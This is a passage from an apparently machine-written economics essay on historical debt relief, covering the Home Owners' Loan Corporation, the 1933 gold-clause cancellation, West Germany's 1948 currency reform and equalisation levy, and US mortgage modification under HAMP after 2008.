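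Lenders agreed because the appraisals were generous. The corporation averaged a house's depressed market price with the cost of rebuilding it and its rental value over the previous ten years. Many lenders preferred to accept safe bonds worth somewhat less than the debt rather than foreclose on a house that no one would buy.

HOLC loans gave homeowners much easier terms, replacing loans that fell due all at once with fixed monthly payments over 15 years at no more than 5 percent interest. Payments on the average loan of $3,039 were about $24 a month. Early borrowers could pay only the interest, under $13 a month, for the first three years. The program therefore worked mainly by improving households' liquidity, and it reduced principal only where the old lender took a loss.

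By June 1936 the Home Owners' Loan Corporation had made just over one million loans worth $3.1 billion. They covered about a tenth of all nonfarm owner-occupied homes and a fifth of those with a mortgage. In 1934 the corporation supplied 71 percent of all new home mortgages by value.

The corporation took only delinquent loans, and almost half of the nearly 1.9 million applications it received were rejected or withdrawn. It would not lend to homeowners who seemed to lack the income to make the new payments. This rule excluded many of the long-term unemployed, for the same reason that judges had turned away Mary Bukowski.

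About 20 percent of the loans made by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) ended in foreclosure or with the owner handing over the house. Life insurance companies foreclosed on only 2.6 percent of the loans they made from 1933 to 1936, but they had chosen their borrowers, whereas every HOLC borrower had already defaulted once. The HOLC counseled borrowers who fell behind, rearranged their payments, and waited an average of two years before foreclosing. Foreclosures peaked during the recession of 1937 and 1938, when unemployment rose again.

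Taxpayers seem to have lost very little. Over its life the corporation earned $352 million from its operations and lost $338 million, mostly on defaulted loans, and it repaid the Treasury's $200 million before it closed in 1951. These figures exclude its free postage and the taxes the government gave up by exempting interest on its bonds. The corporation was also lucky that its borrowing costs fell from 3.6 percent in 1934 to 1.1 percent in the late 1940s, while its borrowers were still paying 4.5 percent or more, and that wartime wages and rising house prices made defaults rare. A similar agency would lose money if its borrowers' incomes never recovered.

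Fishback, Horrace and Kantor compared counties in a 2001 working paper and found little association between HOLC lending and changes in house values or homeownership between 1930 and 1940. The program may still have helped. The HOLC lent most where homeowners were in the most trouble, so a county that received a lot of help and did no worse than its neighbors may have benefited a good deal. Coughlin and Wheelock have no doubt that clearing a million bad loans from lenders' books helped private lending resume, but they do not measure the effect. They also found little evidence that the program encouraged risky lending, but warn that moral hazard might be greater in a crisis caused by reckless lending.

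### The cancellation of gold clauses

Since the Civil War, most long-term debt contracts in the United States had included a gold clause, a promise to repay in gold coin or its equivalent, which protected the lender if the government reduced the value of the dollar. When Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, all federal debt had such a clause, as did most railway and utility bonds and most mortgages. Debts with gold clauses totaled about 120 percent of GDP, according to a History News Network interview with the author of a book on the episode.

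Roosevelt wanted to devalue the dollar in order to raise prices, especially for crops. The official price of gold went from $20.67 an ounce to $35 by early 1934. Under a gold clause, a family that owed $3,000 on its house owed the equivalent of about 145 ounces of gold, and the new price would have changed its debt as follows:

$3,000 × (35 / 20.67) ≈ $5,080

Gold clauses would have increased the dollars borrowers owed by 69 percent, at a time when wages and house prices were far below their 1929 levels. Across all debts with these clauses, the increase would have equaled about 83 percent of a year's GDP. In June 1933 Congress cancelled the clauses, so borrowers could repay in ordinary dollars, one for one.

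Creditors sued, and in February 1935 the Supreme Court let the cancellation stand. Creditors lost the extra 69 percent that their contracts promised, but they did not lose much purchasing power. Consumer prices in 1935 were still about a fifth lower than in 1929, so people who had lent money before the crash were repaid in dollars that bought more than the ones they had lent.

Kroszner (1998), in *Is it Better to Forgive than to Receive?*, studied security prices around the ruling and found that corporate bonds rose along with shares. Shares would be expected to rise, since companies now owed less. The rise in bonds was surprising because it meant investors thought bondholders were better off after losing their claim to extra money. Chicago Booth's *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?* presents this as evidence that coordinated relief can, in some circumstances, benefit both creditors and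 debtors.

Debt overhang and the cost of bankruptcy explain how bondholders could gain from losing the gold clause. Suppose a company is worth $1.1 million as a going concern and owes $1 million in gold-clause bonds. If the courts enforce the clause, it owes $1.69 million and fails. If legal fees, delays and forced sales then use up a fifth of its value, the bondholders share $880,000. If the clause is void, they receive their full $1 million and shareholders keep $100,000. A single bondholder would not give up the clause voluntarily, because he would do better if the others gave it up and he didn't, so the relief had to apply to everyone at once.

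Kroszner's result supports cancelling debts that borrowers could not have paid. It gives little support to cutting ordinary debts, because investors feared that debts would otherwise suddenly rise by 69 percent. The two-day price movement also reflects only what investors expected, and the study covers companies rather than families.

*Leverage Risk and Investment* (2024) compared investment by public companies with and without gold clauses. Investment by those without the clauses recovered earlier than investment in the private sector as a whole. Companies with the clauses recovered later, accounted for much of the slump in public companies' investment in 1933 and 1934, and increased their investment sharply after the ruling. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since railways and utilities relied heavily on gold-clause bonds. But the timing suggests that the cancellation did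 limited good while companies feared a court might reverse it. A modern jubilee that spent two years in litigation could have the same problem.

### How much of the recovery came from debt relief

Devaluation probably did more for the recovery than the moratoria or the HOLC. Crop prices rose almost immediately in the spring of 1933, before the HOLC had bought any mortgages. Research cited by Drall and Rawcliffe found that counties growing the affected crops recovered faster and consumed more, especially where farmers had heavier debts. A farmer whose wheat sold for more could pay a fixed mortgage more easily, so devaluation relieved debtors without changing what they owed. International evidence also supports this view. Bordo and Meissner (2020) conclude in *Original Sin and the Great Depression* that the gold standard prolonged the slump in the countries that stayed on it.

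Government spending also put cash into people's hands more directly than debt relief did. By 1935 farm income was more than 50 percent higher than in 1932, and payments to farmers who agreed to plant less accounted for about a quarter of the improvement since 1933. These payments totaled $1.15 billion between 1933 and 1935, or roughly $380 million a year. Payments due on all of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation's loans, at 15 years and 5 percent, would have been about $290 million a year, so letting a million families stop paying altogether would have freed less cash than the farm program provided. Public works programs did more for the unemployed by paying them wages.

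The HOLC made most of its loans after the economy had passed its lowest point, and Coughlin and Wheelock credit rising incomes with limiting the HOLC's losses. In that respect, debt relief benefited from the recovery more than it contributed to it. The moratoria and the HOLC mattered mainly because they kept families in their homes and on their farms until incomes rose. The evidence doesn't show exactly how much they contributed to the recovery, but their direct effect on total spending was probably small.

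The cancellation of gold clauses more plausibly contributed to the recovery, because devaluation depended on it. If Roosevelt had raised the price of gold and left the clauses in force, crop prices would have risen, but much of the country's long-term debt would have increased by 69 percent, leaving many farmers, homeowners and companies further from solvency than before.

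## West Germany's currency reform of 1948

In June 1948 the American, British and French military governments in western Germany replaced the Reichsmark (RM) with a new currency, the Deutsche Mark (DM). They also cut most private debts by 90 percent. Western Germany had far more money than there were goods to buy, the opposite of the problem Roosevelt faced in 1933, when he wanted to raise prices.

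The Nazi government had paid for rearmament and war largely by creating money, while fixing prices by law from 1936. According to Tribe's *The 1948 Currency Reform* (2001), the money stock rose almost fivefold between 1936 and 1944, while official prices rose 13 percent and national income little more than a third. Output then collapsed to less than half its prewar level. People had cash but little to spend it on at legal prices, so shops hid their stock and companies bartered. Jobs with the occupation authorities attracted people mainly because they came with a midday meal outside the food ration.

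American planners proposed in 1946 to exchange ten old marks for one new one. British officials preferred to let prices rise by up to 100 percent and then make a milder cut of two or three to one, but the Americans refused.

### Money, wages and debts

The military governments announced the change on Friday, June 18, and on Monday the Deutsche Mark became the legal currency. Each person could swap RM 60 in cash for DM 60, about a week's pay. In the public announcement's example, a family of four could pay in 240 old marks and receive DM 160 immediately and DM 80 later (CVCE, *First law on currency reform (20 June 1948)*). The rules for debts and savings followed in a law of June 27, printed in the Karlsruher Neue Zeitung as *Drittes Gesetz zur Neuordnung des Geldwesens* (1948).

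| Claim | Conversion |
|---|---|
| Wages, rents and pensions | RM 1 became DM 1 |
| Private debts, including mortgages | RM 10 became DM 1 |
| Life insurance policies | RM 10 became DM 1 |
| Private bank deposits | RM 10 became DM 1, and DM 0.65 after October 1948 |
| Bank balances of public authorities and the Nazi Party | Void |
| Debts of the Reich (the old German state) | Not converted, so holders received nothing at the time |

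Because wages converted one for one, the reform reduced debts relative to wages. For a worker who earned RM 250 a month and owed RM 2,500, the debt fell from ten months' wages to one. If the law had divided wages by ten as well, the debt would have been just as hard to repay.

Debts taken on over the weekend of June 19 and 20 stayed due in full, so nobody could borrow after the announcement and repay a tenth, as Solon's friends had supposedly done in Athens. The Americans had secretly printed the new notes in Washington, and German experts had worked on the plan in an isolated barracks near Kassel. Despite the secrecy, people expected some kind of reform, and manufacturers stockpiled materials and half-finished goods while they waited for better money.

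Bank deposits had to shrink because they were part of the excess money, and loans had to shrink with them to keep the banks' books in balance. Suppose a bank had lent RM 100 million and owed its depositors RM 95 million. If the law had cut only the loans, the bank would have had DM 10 million to meet claims of DM 95 million. If it had cut only the deposits, the bank's shareholders would have gained about DM 85 million at the savers' expense. Cutting both left DM 10 million of loans and DM 9.5 million of deposits.

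Banks' claims on the Reich were now worthless, so the states of western Germany gave the banks new claims on public funds, at 3 percent interest, to cover what they owed depositors and leave them with adequate capital. Savers and the government absorbed the losses, so the reform did not cause the lender bankruptcies that Hudson and Goodhart warn would follow from cancelling a whole category of debt.

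### A mortgage and a savings account

Take a single person with RM 10,000 in a savings account, which was more than three years' pay. The bank first deducted RM 540. The saver had already received DM 60 for only RM 60 in cash, and at ten to one those DM 60 should have cost RM 600. The remaining RM 9,460 became DM 946, half of it in an account the saver could use and half in a blocked account. In October the military governments cancelled 70 percent of the blocked half, released 20 percent and set aside 10 percent for investment. The saver ended up with:

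DM 473 + DM 95 + DM 47 = DM 615

That was about ten weeks' pay. Many people had no such savings to lose. Tribe cites an estimate that 28 percent of adults in the American zone had no bank account in early 1946.

The reform turned a RM 10,000 mortgage into a debt of DM 1,000 to the lender. The homeowner's apparent gain of DM 9,000 lasted only until September 1948, when a new law gave the state a claim on the same house for that amount. According to *Die Umstellungsgrundschulden am 31. März 1950*, a survey by the federal statistical office (Statistisches Bundesamt), the state's claim had the same interest and repayment terms as the old mortgage, and the original lender usually administered it. At 5 percent interest, the homeowner would have paid the lender DM 50 a year and the state DM 450, the same total as before.

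Someone who had both the mortgage and the savings account fared badly:

| | Before the reform | End of 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | RM 10,000 | DM 615 |
| Owed to the lender | RM 10,000 | DM 1,000 |
| Owed to the state | None | DM 9,000 |

This household could have paid off its mortgage on any day before the reform. Six months later, it owed about DM 9,400 more than it had, while its wages were roughly the same.

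A separate reform in the Soviet zone a few days later gave small savers better terms. It exchanged savings of up to RM 100 at one to one and savings of up to RM 1,000 at five to one, and the authorities investigated balances above RM 5,000 for war profits and black-market earnings.

### The equalisation of burdens

The currency reform hurt people who had saved money and spared people who owned things. Farmers kept their farms, and families whose houses had survived the bombing kept their houses, while millions of others had lost their homes to bombs or had fled or been expelled from the east. The military governments knew this was unfair. In the preamble to their first currency law, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, they gave German legislators until December 31, 1948, to equalise the burdens.

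The main equalization-of-burdens law did not come until 1952. In its *Schriftlicher Bericht des Ausschusses für den Lastenausgleich*, the Bundestag committee argued that savers alone had paid for removing the excess money, while owners of houses, land and businesses had contributed nothing and had usually gained 90 percent of what they owed. The committee considered it a matter of justice to claim these gains. The bill therefore included a mortgage-gains levy, which continued the state's claim on the cancelled part of each mortgage, and a credit-gains levy for businesses. Households with unsecured personal loans probably kept their gains.

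The largest charge was a 50 percent levy on the property people owned on the day of the reform, whether or not they had been in debt. Money and shares were exempt. The committee called immediate payment utopian because most of the wealth was in farms, houses and factories that owners couldn't divide without damaging them. It spread the payments over 30 years so that owners could normally pay from their income. An owner with DM 40,000 of taxable property would owe DM 20,000, or about DM 670 a year before interest.

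The committee expected to raise a total of almost DM 60 billion. The money was to pay for lost property and household goods, pensions for victims who were too old or ill to work, loans to help refugees start again, and housing. In the early years most of it was to go to people in need, with compensation in proportion to losses coming later. Committee members admitted that the payments would look modest, and sometimes plainly inadequate, beside the losses. The Bundestag also worked on a separate bill to give extra compensation to people who had held their savings since January 1940.

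By March 1950 the state had about 1.94 million claims on mortgaged property, worth DM 13.6 billion. Collecting them all in full would have ruined some owners, so the tax authorities could waive a claim in proportion to war damage. Owners who rebuilt could also have the claim reduced if the building's income didn't cover the payments. According to a later Federal Fiscal Court ruling published by Haufe, the 1952 law also let the state waive payments on the mortgage-gains levy that a property's net income could not cover.

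These rules considered whether the property could support the payments, not whether its owner had a job. A laid-off worker in an undamaged house might have had little claim to a waiver. But the arrangement shows that a government can cancel debts under one law, charge the people who gain under another law, and direct the money to those who need it. Goodhart and Hudson (2018), in *Some ways to introduce a modern debt Jubilee*, suggest funding a present-day cancellation in a similar way, mostly from a tax on land or property.

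### Hudson's claim

Hudson (2020), in *Corona Debt Jubilee*, calls the reform Germany's "modern debt jubilee". He writes that it wiped out 90 percent of government and private debt and left the country almost debt-free, with low production costs. This supports his wider view that cancelling debts keeps societies stable.

Private lenders lost about 90 percent of their claims, while the Reich's creditors received nothing at the time. Mayer and Schnabl (2021) treat the reform as one way for a state to escape its own debts. That is a fair description of its effect on the public finances, although the states also gave banks new claims, which were themselves public debt.

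The claim is mostly wrong for homeowners, who still owed the full amount, nine-tenths of it to a different creditor, and whose payments did not fall. Businesses did better for a few years, until the credit-gains levy. The reform was still a jubilee, but the levies took back much of what debtors had gained. It isn't evidence that relieving mortgage borrowers starts a boom, since most of them received little lasting relief.

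### Output, prices and unemployment

Goods reappeared in the shops almost overnight. The index of industrial production rose from 54 in June 1948 to 100, its 1936 level, in June 1950, according to Hansson (1991) in *The Importance of Being Earnest*. He thinks this overstates the growth, because companies were also selling hoarded goods and moving black-market trade onto the books.

Official prices rose at an annual rate of 30 percent in the second half of 1948, partly because the authorities were unblocking bank balances and banks were lending freely. Wages were frozen until November, so real pay fell, and workers held a one-day general strike on November 12. In December the central bank tightened credit sharply. The cost-of-living index then fell from 112 to 100 by March 1950, and bankruptcies increased.

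Unemployment rose from 3.7 percent in June 1948 to 5.3 percent in December and 12.2 percent in March 1950, when about two million people were out of work. Refugees suffered most. Some of the increase came from people leaving the black market and registering for work, and employment grew slightly over the two years, from 13.5 to 13.8 million. But companies also laid off workers. Before the reform, they could keep idle workers because they paid them in nearly worthless marks. Afterward, they had to pay wages in money that customers were reluctant to spend.

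Families had little to fall back on when this happened. Household savings came to about DM 4.5 billion after conversion, and Tribe cites an estimate that a spending spree cut them to DM 300 million within three months. Many people apparently didn't realize how much of their savings they were spending, because the blocked accounts weren't cancelled until October. So the reform destroyed much of the liquid savings a laid-off worker would have needed, while mortgage payments stayed the same.

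The government announced an employment and housing program in early 1950. Unemployment fell by 2.2 percentage points between April and June, before most of the program could have taken effect.

### What caused the recovery

Econlib, an economics website, attributes the recovery mainly to the new currency and the end of price controls, and partly to lower tax rates. The timing supports this for the first weeks. Shopkeepers who had refused Reichsmarks on Saturday were selling for Deutsche Marks on Monday, and no foreign loan or debt cancellation could have filled shop windows so fast. But the goods already existed, so their reappearance is weak evidence about the following years. Price controls also ended in stages, and rents, essential foods, coal and steel remained controlled.

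Popular accounts usually credit Ludwig Erhard, the economic director of the American and British zones, who later became chancellor. World Finance's *The German economic miracle, then and now* reports the historian Carl-Ludwig Holtfrerich's argument that Erhard had no role in designing the currency reform. This fits Tribe's account of an Allied plan that German experts drafted in detail. The lifting of price controls, however, was a German initiative.

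Others doubt that the reform mattered so much. Tribe cites scholars who emphasize Marshall Plan aid from the United States, plentiful labor, Europe's general recovery and the Korean War, which increased demand for German exports. Grünbacher, in *When the Deutsch Mark Was In Short Supply*, regards the popular story of the reform as a myth that hides its social costs and the shortage of money for rebuilding. However, Econlib's *The Myth of the Marshall Plan* rejects the view that the first aid payments started the revival.

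Hansson argues that the upswing of 1950 came mostly from the supply side, as new investments began to produce and workers moved to more useful jobs. An upswing driven by extra spending should have raised prices, but prices didn't rise. This helps explain why unemployment was so high before the upswing, since old jobs disappeared before new ones arrived.

Tobias Straumann, another economic historian, argues that the growth would not have lasted without the London Debt Agreement of 1953, which removed the threat of huge reparations. That agreement covered Germany's foreign debts, so it provides little evidence about household debt relief. Begović (2026) reviews Straumann's book alongside Holtfrerich's and treats the currency reform and the London agreement as competing explanations for the same growth.

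The effect of cancelling domestic debts is the hardest to isolate, because the cancellation came within days of the new currency and the tax cuts. It probably helped most by freeing the public budget from the Reich's debts and by lowering companies' interest bills. But companies financed 75 percent of the first year's investment from retained profits or short-term credit, and frozen wages and rising prices would have raised those profits even without debt relief.

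## US mortgage relief after the 2008 financial crisis

House prices in the United States fell by more than a quarter between 2006 and 2012, and unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009. Lenders started more than 700,000 foreclosures in 2007 and two million in 2008. The US government paid mortgage companies to change the terms of individual loans. This was not a debt jubilee, because the government never cancelled a whole class of debts as the military governments in postwar Germany did. It is still some of the best evidence on what a jubilee might do, because economists could compare borrowers who had a large part of their principal forgiven with borrowers who only got lower monthly payments.

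### The dispute over principal

Timothy Geithner, Treasury secretary from 2009 to 2013, later wrote that the government's biggest debate was whether to cut what homeowners owed or just what they paid each month. The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi made the best-known case for cutting principal in *House of Debt* (2014). They argued that a mortgage puts the first losses from falling prices on the people least able to bear them. Suppose a family buys a $200,000 house with $20,000 of its own money, and the price falls by 20 percent. The family has lost everything it put in and owes $20,000 more than the house is worth, while the lender still has a claim to the full $180,000.

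Indebted homeowners usually have little wealth besides their homes, and they spend more of each extra dollar than their creditors do. When their wealth disappears, they cut their spending sharply, and local shops and restaurants lay people off, including people who never had a mortgage. Foreclosures then push house prices down further. Mian and Sufi concluded that making lenders share the loss would have kept total spending higher and saved jobs.

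In a 2013 study, Atif Mian, Kamalesh Rao and Amir Sufi estimated that homeowners cut their spending by about nine cents a year for each dollar of housing wealth they lost. In areas where the average mortgage exceeded 90 percent of the home's value, the figure was 18 cents. If the 18-cent rate also applied to debt relief, forgiving $67,000 of principal would raise a family's spending by about $12,000 a year.

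Many economists agreed that the government should cut mortgage principal, including Martin Feldstein, who had advised Ronald Reagan, and Christina Romer, who had advised Barack Obama. John Geanakoplos and Susan Koniak wrote in 2009 that a plan to cut payments but not principal "wastes taxpayer money and won't fix the problem."

Opponents of reducing principal objected mainly to the cost. Janice Eberly and Arvind Krishnamurthy argued in 2014 that if people default because they are short of cash, relief should reach them while they are short. With $30,000, a lender could cut a borrower's payments by $680 a month for almost four years. Taking the same $30,000 off the principal of a 30-year loan at 6 percent would lower the payment by only about $180 a month, even if the lender recalculated it.

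Contracts and concerns about moral hazard also limited principal reduction. Lenders had sold many mortgages to investors in pools, and companies called servicers collected the payments. About 22 percent of the agreements covering these pools explicitly barred servicers from reducing principal. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies the government had taken over in 2008, did not forgive principal either. In 2012 Edward DeMarco, who ran the agency supervising them, refused to change this, partly because he feared that borrowers who were paying would stop in order to qualify. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner publicly objected. In April 2009 the Senate had also voted down a proposal to let bankruptcy judges reduce a mortgage to the value of the home.

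### The Home Affordable Modification Program

President Obama announced the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) in February 2009, with a budget of $75 billion. It paid servicers to change the terms of mortgages so that the monthly payment fell to 31 percent of the borrower's income for at least five years.

Borrowers had to live in the home, owe no more than $729,750, and be behind on the mortgage or about to fall behind. Their payments had to exceed 31 percent of their income, and they had to declare that they were in financial hardship and lacked savings. The servicer then estimated whether investors would collect more with a modification than without one. If so, the borrower began a trial that typically lasted about six months, and got a permanent modification after making the new payments and supplying the paperwork.

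The average payment fell by $680 a month, or 38 percent. That implies a drop from about $1,790 to $1,110, which is 31 percent of a monthly income of roughly $3,600. So the program suited a worker who had found another job at lower pay, or a couple who had lost one of two wages. It did much less for a household with no income, because a payment set at 31 percent of income would be zero and the lender would do better to foreclose. The Treasury added a temporary payment pause for unemployed borrowers in 2010.

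### Why HAMP reached fewer people than planned

The government expected the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) to help three to four million homeowners by the end of 2012. Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2012) estimated in *Policy Intervention in Debt Renegotiation* that it would produce only about one million extra permanent modifications by then. HAMP eventually modified 1.7 million loans, after the government extended it several times.

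To estimate how many loans servicers would have modified without HAMP, the researchers compared owner-occupiers with landlords and other investors, whose loans did not qualify at first. Their records covered about 64 percent of US mortgages. About 84 of every 100 permanent HAMP modifications were additional, and the rest replaced modifications that servicers would have made anyway.

Only about 53 percent of HAMP trial modifications became permanent. Among the 16 large servicers in the data, the least active started trials on 0.07 percent of eligible loans in an average quarter and the most active on 0.85 percent, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in borrowers, loans and regions. The servicers that modified few loans under HAMP had also modified few before the program existed.

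The fees for modifying loans were probably not too low. A servicer got $1,000 for each completed modification and up to $1,000 a year for three years if the borrower kept paying, compared with the $400 to $1,000 a year it normally earned for handling a $200,000 loan. The less active servicers seem to have lacked staff and organization. They had more loans per employee, trained their employees less, left callers waiting longer and dropped more calls. They turned down applications for permanent modifications mainly because information was missing. With so few servicers the link is only suggestive, but it is plausible because the program needed someone to check each borrower's income, hardship and documents.

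Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) would have produced about 70 percent more permanent loan modifications if the less active servicers, which handled three-quarters of the loans, had matched the others. That would have meant more than 700,000 additional modifications and up to 380,000 fewer foreclosures. A relief program that requires each borrower to apply can work only as fast as its offices can process applications, and in a wave of layoffs those applications would arrive all at once.

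The modifications helped borrowers avoid foreclosure. Applicants whose test showed a small gain for investors had a 28 percentage point lower chance of foreclosure within three years than similar applicants whose test showed a small loss and who therefore got no HAMP modification. The researchers estimate that the program would prevent about 600,000 foreclosures by the end of 2012, though servicers may only have delayed some of them. They found no sign that people missed payments on purpose to qualify, and they credit the trial period and hardship checks for this. The mortgage company mentioned earlier, whose generous offer set off extra defaults, had screened borrowers far less strictly.

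### What forgiving $67,000 did

In 2010 the government added a version of HAMP that forgave principal, in response to the argument that debt levels were causing defaults and holding back spending. The original and new versions used different methods to cut the mortgage payment to 31 percent of income for five years.

Under the standard version, the servicer first lowered the interest rate to as little as 2 percent for five years. If the payment was still too high, it extended the loan to as long as 40 years, and then deferred part of the balance, without interest, until the end of the loan. Under the new version, the servicer first forgave principal until the payment reached the target or the loan fell to 115 percent of the home's value, whichever came first. If the payment was still too high, it then used the standard steps. About 241,000 borrowers got the new version, and the government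 paid an average of $21,000 extra for each.

This gave Ganong and Noel a natural experiment, in which rules or chance give similar people different treatment. Borrowers who got the new version had $67,000 more forgiven on average than those who got the standard one, but both groups paid the same amount each month for five years. For someone who repaid on schedule, the forgiveness was worth about $34,000 in today's money, and nearly all of that benefit came years later.

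To measure spending, the researchers used credit records for about 106,000 underwater households that qualified for either version, and compared how spending changed from the year before the modification to the year after. Which version people got depended partly on which company owned or serviced the loan, since some lenders disliked forgiving principal and some servicers doubted they had the right to do it. Spending had followed the same path in both groups before the modification. The researchers also compared people within the same metropolitan area and month, so that differences in local housing markets would not distort the result.

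Forgiveness had no detectable effect on spending. Credit card spending rose by less than $2 a month and car spending by less than $10. Scaled up to all retail spending, the increase is 0.3 cents a year for each dollar forgiven, and at most 0.8 cents. For $67,000 of forgiveness, the central estimate is about $200 of extra spending a year, compared with the $12,000 implied by the 18-cent figure.

Poor data seems unlikely to explain the result of zero. In both groups, card and car spending fell before the modification and started to recover when the payment dropped, so the records pick up changes in spending. JPMorgan Chase's own records for nearly 23,000 customers showed the same result for card spending.

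### The $30,000 cutoff

Ganong and Noel used a cutoff to measure the effect of forgiveness on default. Comparing the same two groups would not work because a modification resets every loan to "up to date", which erases the differences that existed before it. Before offering a modification, the servicer entered the borrower's details into a Treasury formula that estimated how much investors could expect to collect with and without forgiveness. The share of borrowers who received forgiveness jumped by 41 percentage points where the estimated gain to investors from forgiving debt passed zero.

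Borrowers just above and just below zero were otherwise very similar, and their monthly payments fell by the same amount. But those just above zero had $30,000 more debt forgiven, which lowered the typical loan by 11 percent of the home's value. If owing less made people more willing to keep paying, defaults should have been lower just above zero.

Forgiving mortgage principal did not measurably reduce default. Over an average of three years, the default rate (falling 90 days behind) differed by less than one percentage point between borrowers who received principal forgiveness and those who did not. The data rule out a reduction of more than five points. The Treasury formula had predicted a reduction of 6.6 points, so some lenders who relied on it forgave principal and gained nothing from it.

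Forgiveness was therefore an expensive way of preventing foreclosures. The government spent about $10,000 per loan on forgiveness of this size. On the most favorable reading of the data, it prevented 1.8 completed foreclosures per 100 loans:

$10,000 / 0.018 ≈ $556,000 per foreclosure prevented

The US housing department had put the cost of a foreclosure to society at about $51,000.

### Why owners could not spend the gain

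Forgiveness under HAMP rarely enabled owners to sell their homes or borrow against them. Suppose a family owed $297,000 on a house worth $200,000. After $67,000 of forgiveness, it would owe $230,000, or 115 percent of the home's value. To sell the house, it would need another $30,000 to pay off the loan. If a bank would lend up to 80 percent of a home's value, the family could borrow nothing until it owed less than $160,000 or the house was worth more than $287,500, 44 percent above its current value.

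The gap between the $12,000 and the $200 exists because owners in the earlier studies generally had some equity to borrow against, while owners far underwater have to wait years before they have any. In principle the family could save less now because it expects to be better off later, but people who have just missed several mortgage payments rarely have savings to draw on.

### What cutting the payment did

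The Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) was open only to borrowers whose mortgage payments exceeded 31 percent of their income. Borrowers below that cutoff could get only a private modification, and JPMorgan Chase's private program aimed to cut payments by at least 30 percent. HAMP reduced payments only to 31 percent of income, so it offered borrowers just above the cutoff almost no reduction. The rules also barred servicers from offering private modifications to anyone who qualified for HAMP, on the assumption that the subsidized version must be better.

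Borrowers just below 31 percent therefore got payment cuts that were 18 percentage points larger. Chase made these cuts mainly by extending the loans, so these borrowers paid less for 22 years and then more for another 18. The present value of what they owed hardly changed.

About 32 percent of borrowers just above the line defaulted within two years. Ganong and Noel found that the rate below the line was 6 percentage points lower, even though those borrowers had about $7,000 less principal forgiven. Each 1 percent cut in the payment reduced defaults by about 1 percent. The result was almost the same for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although the borrowers on the two sides of the line were not as well matched.

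To see how an extension works, consider a typical loan in the study, with $248,000 outstanding at 6.7 percent and 23 years to run. Stretching it to 40 years cuts the payment from about $1,764 a month to $1,487. The borrower then pays about $227,000 more in total, in 17 years of additional payments. But this need not cost the lender anything, because it is really lending the borrower the difference each month at 6.7 percent. When new mortgages paid only about 4 percent, the lender was better off with the longer loan:

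| Way of cutting the payment by 10 percent | Effect on the value of the lender's claim |
|---|---|
| Extending the loan | Gain of nearly $20,000 |
| Lowering the interest rate for five years | Loss of about $14,000 |
| Setting aside principal, lowering the rate permanently or forgiving principal | Loss of $22,000 to $32,000, with forgiveness the most expensive |

These figures assume that the borrower repays on schedule and that the lender is not short of money. A bank at risk of failing in 2009 might have preferred the cash. The figures also assume that interest rates had fallen since the borrower took out the mortgage. If rates had risen, extending the mortgage would have cost the lender money.

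By Ganong and Noel's analysis, the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) was badly designed. It lowered the interest rate before extending the loan, and they estimate that the same payment cuts could have cost lenders and taxpayers $63,000 less per loan, or $108 billion in all. About 40 percent of HAMP borrowers would have gotten a bigger payment cut from an unsubsidized private program like Chase's. For the same money, HAMP could have cut payments much further and avoided about 240,000 defaults.

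### How far the result goes

These results are strong evidence against write-downs that leave borrowers underwater and their payments unchanged. They are much weaker evidence about writing loans down to below the value of the house, because few HAMP borrowers got that. Owners with equity can sell if they lose their income, so a larger write-down could prevent defaults that a smaller one can't. In the later work described above, Ganong and Noel found that about a quarter of underwater defaults required both a life event and negative equity, so a write-down large enough to restore equity might have prevented many of them.

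Forgiving all the debt that exceeded the value of borrowers' homes would have been extremely expensive. The average underwater borrower whom servicers considered for forgiveness owed about $100,000 more than the home was worth, and most of these borrowers would not have lost their homes within three years even without forgiveness. Ganong and Noel calculate that even if forgiving the full $100,000 prevented every foreclosure, lenders would have to forgive about $5 million for each foreclosure prevented.

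The borrowers were also unusual in that they had fallen behind on their mortgages or were about to, had declared few savings, and had just had their payments cut sharply. Forgiveness might do more for people who have had no other help, especially if it also lowers their payments. The study followed spending for only one year, while most of the value of forgiveness came after the fifth. The published version, *Liquidity versus Wealth in Household Debt Obligations* (Ganong and Noel 2020), accordingly limits its conclusion about liquidity to the borrowers in its sample.

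### Effects on neighbors and jobs

Mian and Sufi argued that mortgage relief would help the whole economy, which comparisons between borrowers can't fully test. If relief keeps a family in its home, the neighbors benefit because one fewer house goes to a forced sale. If the family spends more, shop workers benefit, even those without a mortgage. Ganong and Noel compared people in the same city and month, so benefits shared equally across a city would not appear in their results.

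Agarwal and colleagues studied the local effects of mortgage modification by comparing zip codes. In 352 of them, servicers that were good at modifying loans handled about 50 percent of mortgages, while in 352 similar zip codes they handled about 6 percent. The first group had fewer foreclosures, faster growth in house prices, fewer missed payments on other consumer debts and more car purchases. A typical difference in these servicers' share of loans was associated with a quarterly foreclosure rate about 15 percent lower. The servicers had been in place for years, so local conditions during the crisis are unlikely to explain where they were concentrated, though they may also have treated their customers better in other ways.

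According to a co-author of the economist Tomasz Piskorski, writing on the education website PolicyEd, regions without household debt relief took about four years longer to recover in spending, house prices and employment. Regions that got relief may have differed in other ways, and the relief included more than principal reductions, so the figure is not evidence for write-downs in particular.

*Macroeconomic Effects of Debt Relief* (2019), by Adrien Auclert, Will Dobbie and Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, comes closest to measuring the effect of debt relief on jobs. It uses differences between US states in how much property people can keep when they go bankrupt. Texas and Florida set no limit on the value of a home that a bankrupt owner can protect, while other states protect only a small amount of equity. People benefit more from bankruptcy where the law protects more property, so more of them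 have their credit card and other unsecured debts cancelled. Many of these differences predate the housing boom, so they were not a response to the recession.

States with more generous rules had larger write-downs of unsecured debt during the recession and lost fewer jobs in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants. If debt relief works by raising local spending, it should affect these jobs more than jobs at a factory that sells all over the country, which depends little on local customers.

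Comparing states does not give the national effect, because families in generous states also buy cars and furniture made elsewhere. To estimate the national effect, the researchers built a model of the whole economy and concluded that the debt cancelled in bankruptcy raised total US employment during the recession by almost 2 percent. That is roughly two and a half million jobs, based on the country's roughly 138 million payroll jobs before the recession.

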